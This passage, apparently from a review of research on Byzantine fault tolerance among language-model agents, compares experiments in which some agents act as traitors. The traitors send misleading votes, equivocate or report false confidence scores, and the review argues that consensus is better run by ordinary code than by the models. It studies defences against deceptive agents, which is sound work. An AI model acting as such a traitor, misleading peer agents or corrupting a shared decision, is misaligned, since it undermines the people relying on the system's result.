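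| Luo and colleagues | Random votes and trust weights in a numerical simulation | No, although the description of possible attacks includes contradictory votes | Not in the simulation; volunteers rated the real models' answers | The weights and the leader that assigns them |

None of these results contradicts the 3f + 1 theorem, which means only that every protocol with fewer than 3f + 1 agents is vulnerable to some attack. The simulated agents followed a script or did their best, so they never looked for such an attack.

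Agreement also depends on whether agents can recognise a correct answer. If they can, they can accept it from anyone, and the number of liars no longer matters much. The Byzantine generals had no such test, because neither "attack" nor "retreat" was correct in itself. The agents in DecentLLMs sign their messages and know the maximum message delay. Under these conditions an honest majority is enough for consensus, so tolerating 43% faulty evaluators is consistent with the classical results.

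### Should the model or ordinary code run the protocol?

In the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, the language models had to work out how to reach agreement. In DecentLLMs, ordinary code runs the protocol and the models only supply answers and scores. Anand and Pappas tested an intermediate design, in which the filter is code but the model still chooses the next number.

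In a number game with nine agents, Berdoz and colleagues query each model twice per round, once for a number and once for a vote, so a game that times out after 50 rounds uses 900 model calls and produces no decision. If code ran the protocol instead, it would call each model once for a number and post the numbers where every agent could see them, and every agent would take the median. This would take nine calls and one round. The median would lie within the range of the honest agents' starting numbers, though it might not be one of them.

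If traitors could equivocate, the program could instead run the phase-king algorithm, which takes six rounds to tolerate one fault and needs no further model calls. Each agent should run its own copy of the program. A traitor can tamper with its own copy, but the theorem already covers that case. If one computer runs the protocol for all the agents, as in these simulations, they all have to trust it.

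None of these published experiments compares the two designs directly. The closest is the filter test by Anand and Pappas, which kept the models and the traitors' instructions the same and found that a few lines of code accounted for most of the difference in results. This supports moving at least the mechanical steps out of the model and into code, such as sorting, counting and breaking ties.

The case for code would hold even if a future model won every number game, because those results would be evidence only about the attacks that researchers had tried. The proof of a classical protocol covers every message a traitor could send, provided that honest agents follow the protocol whatever they read, as a program with a fixed message format does.

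Code cannot make the models' judgments good, as the scores in DecentLLMs show, and models whose votes are fixed cannot respond to each other's reasons. A designer could let the models discuss the question first and then collect one final vote from each. A traitor could still mislead the others during the discussion but could not interfere with the count.

It is still unknown how language-model agents behave near the 3f + 1 bound. Lee and colleagues include equivocation in their definition of an adversary, but their test of CP-WBFT relied on a false confidence score. In the number games, every traitor had to send the same message to everyone, and the frontier model in the colour game faced no traitors.
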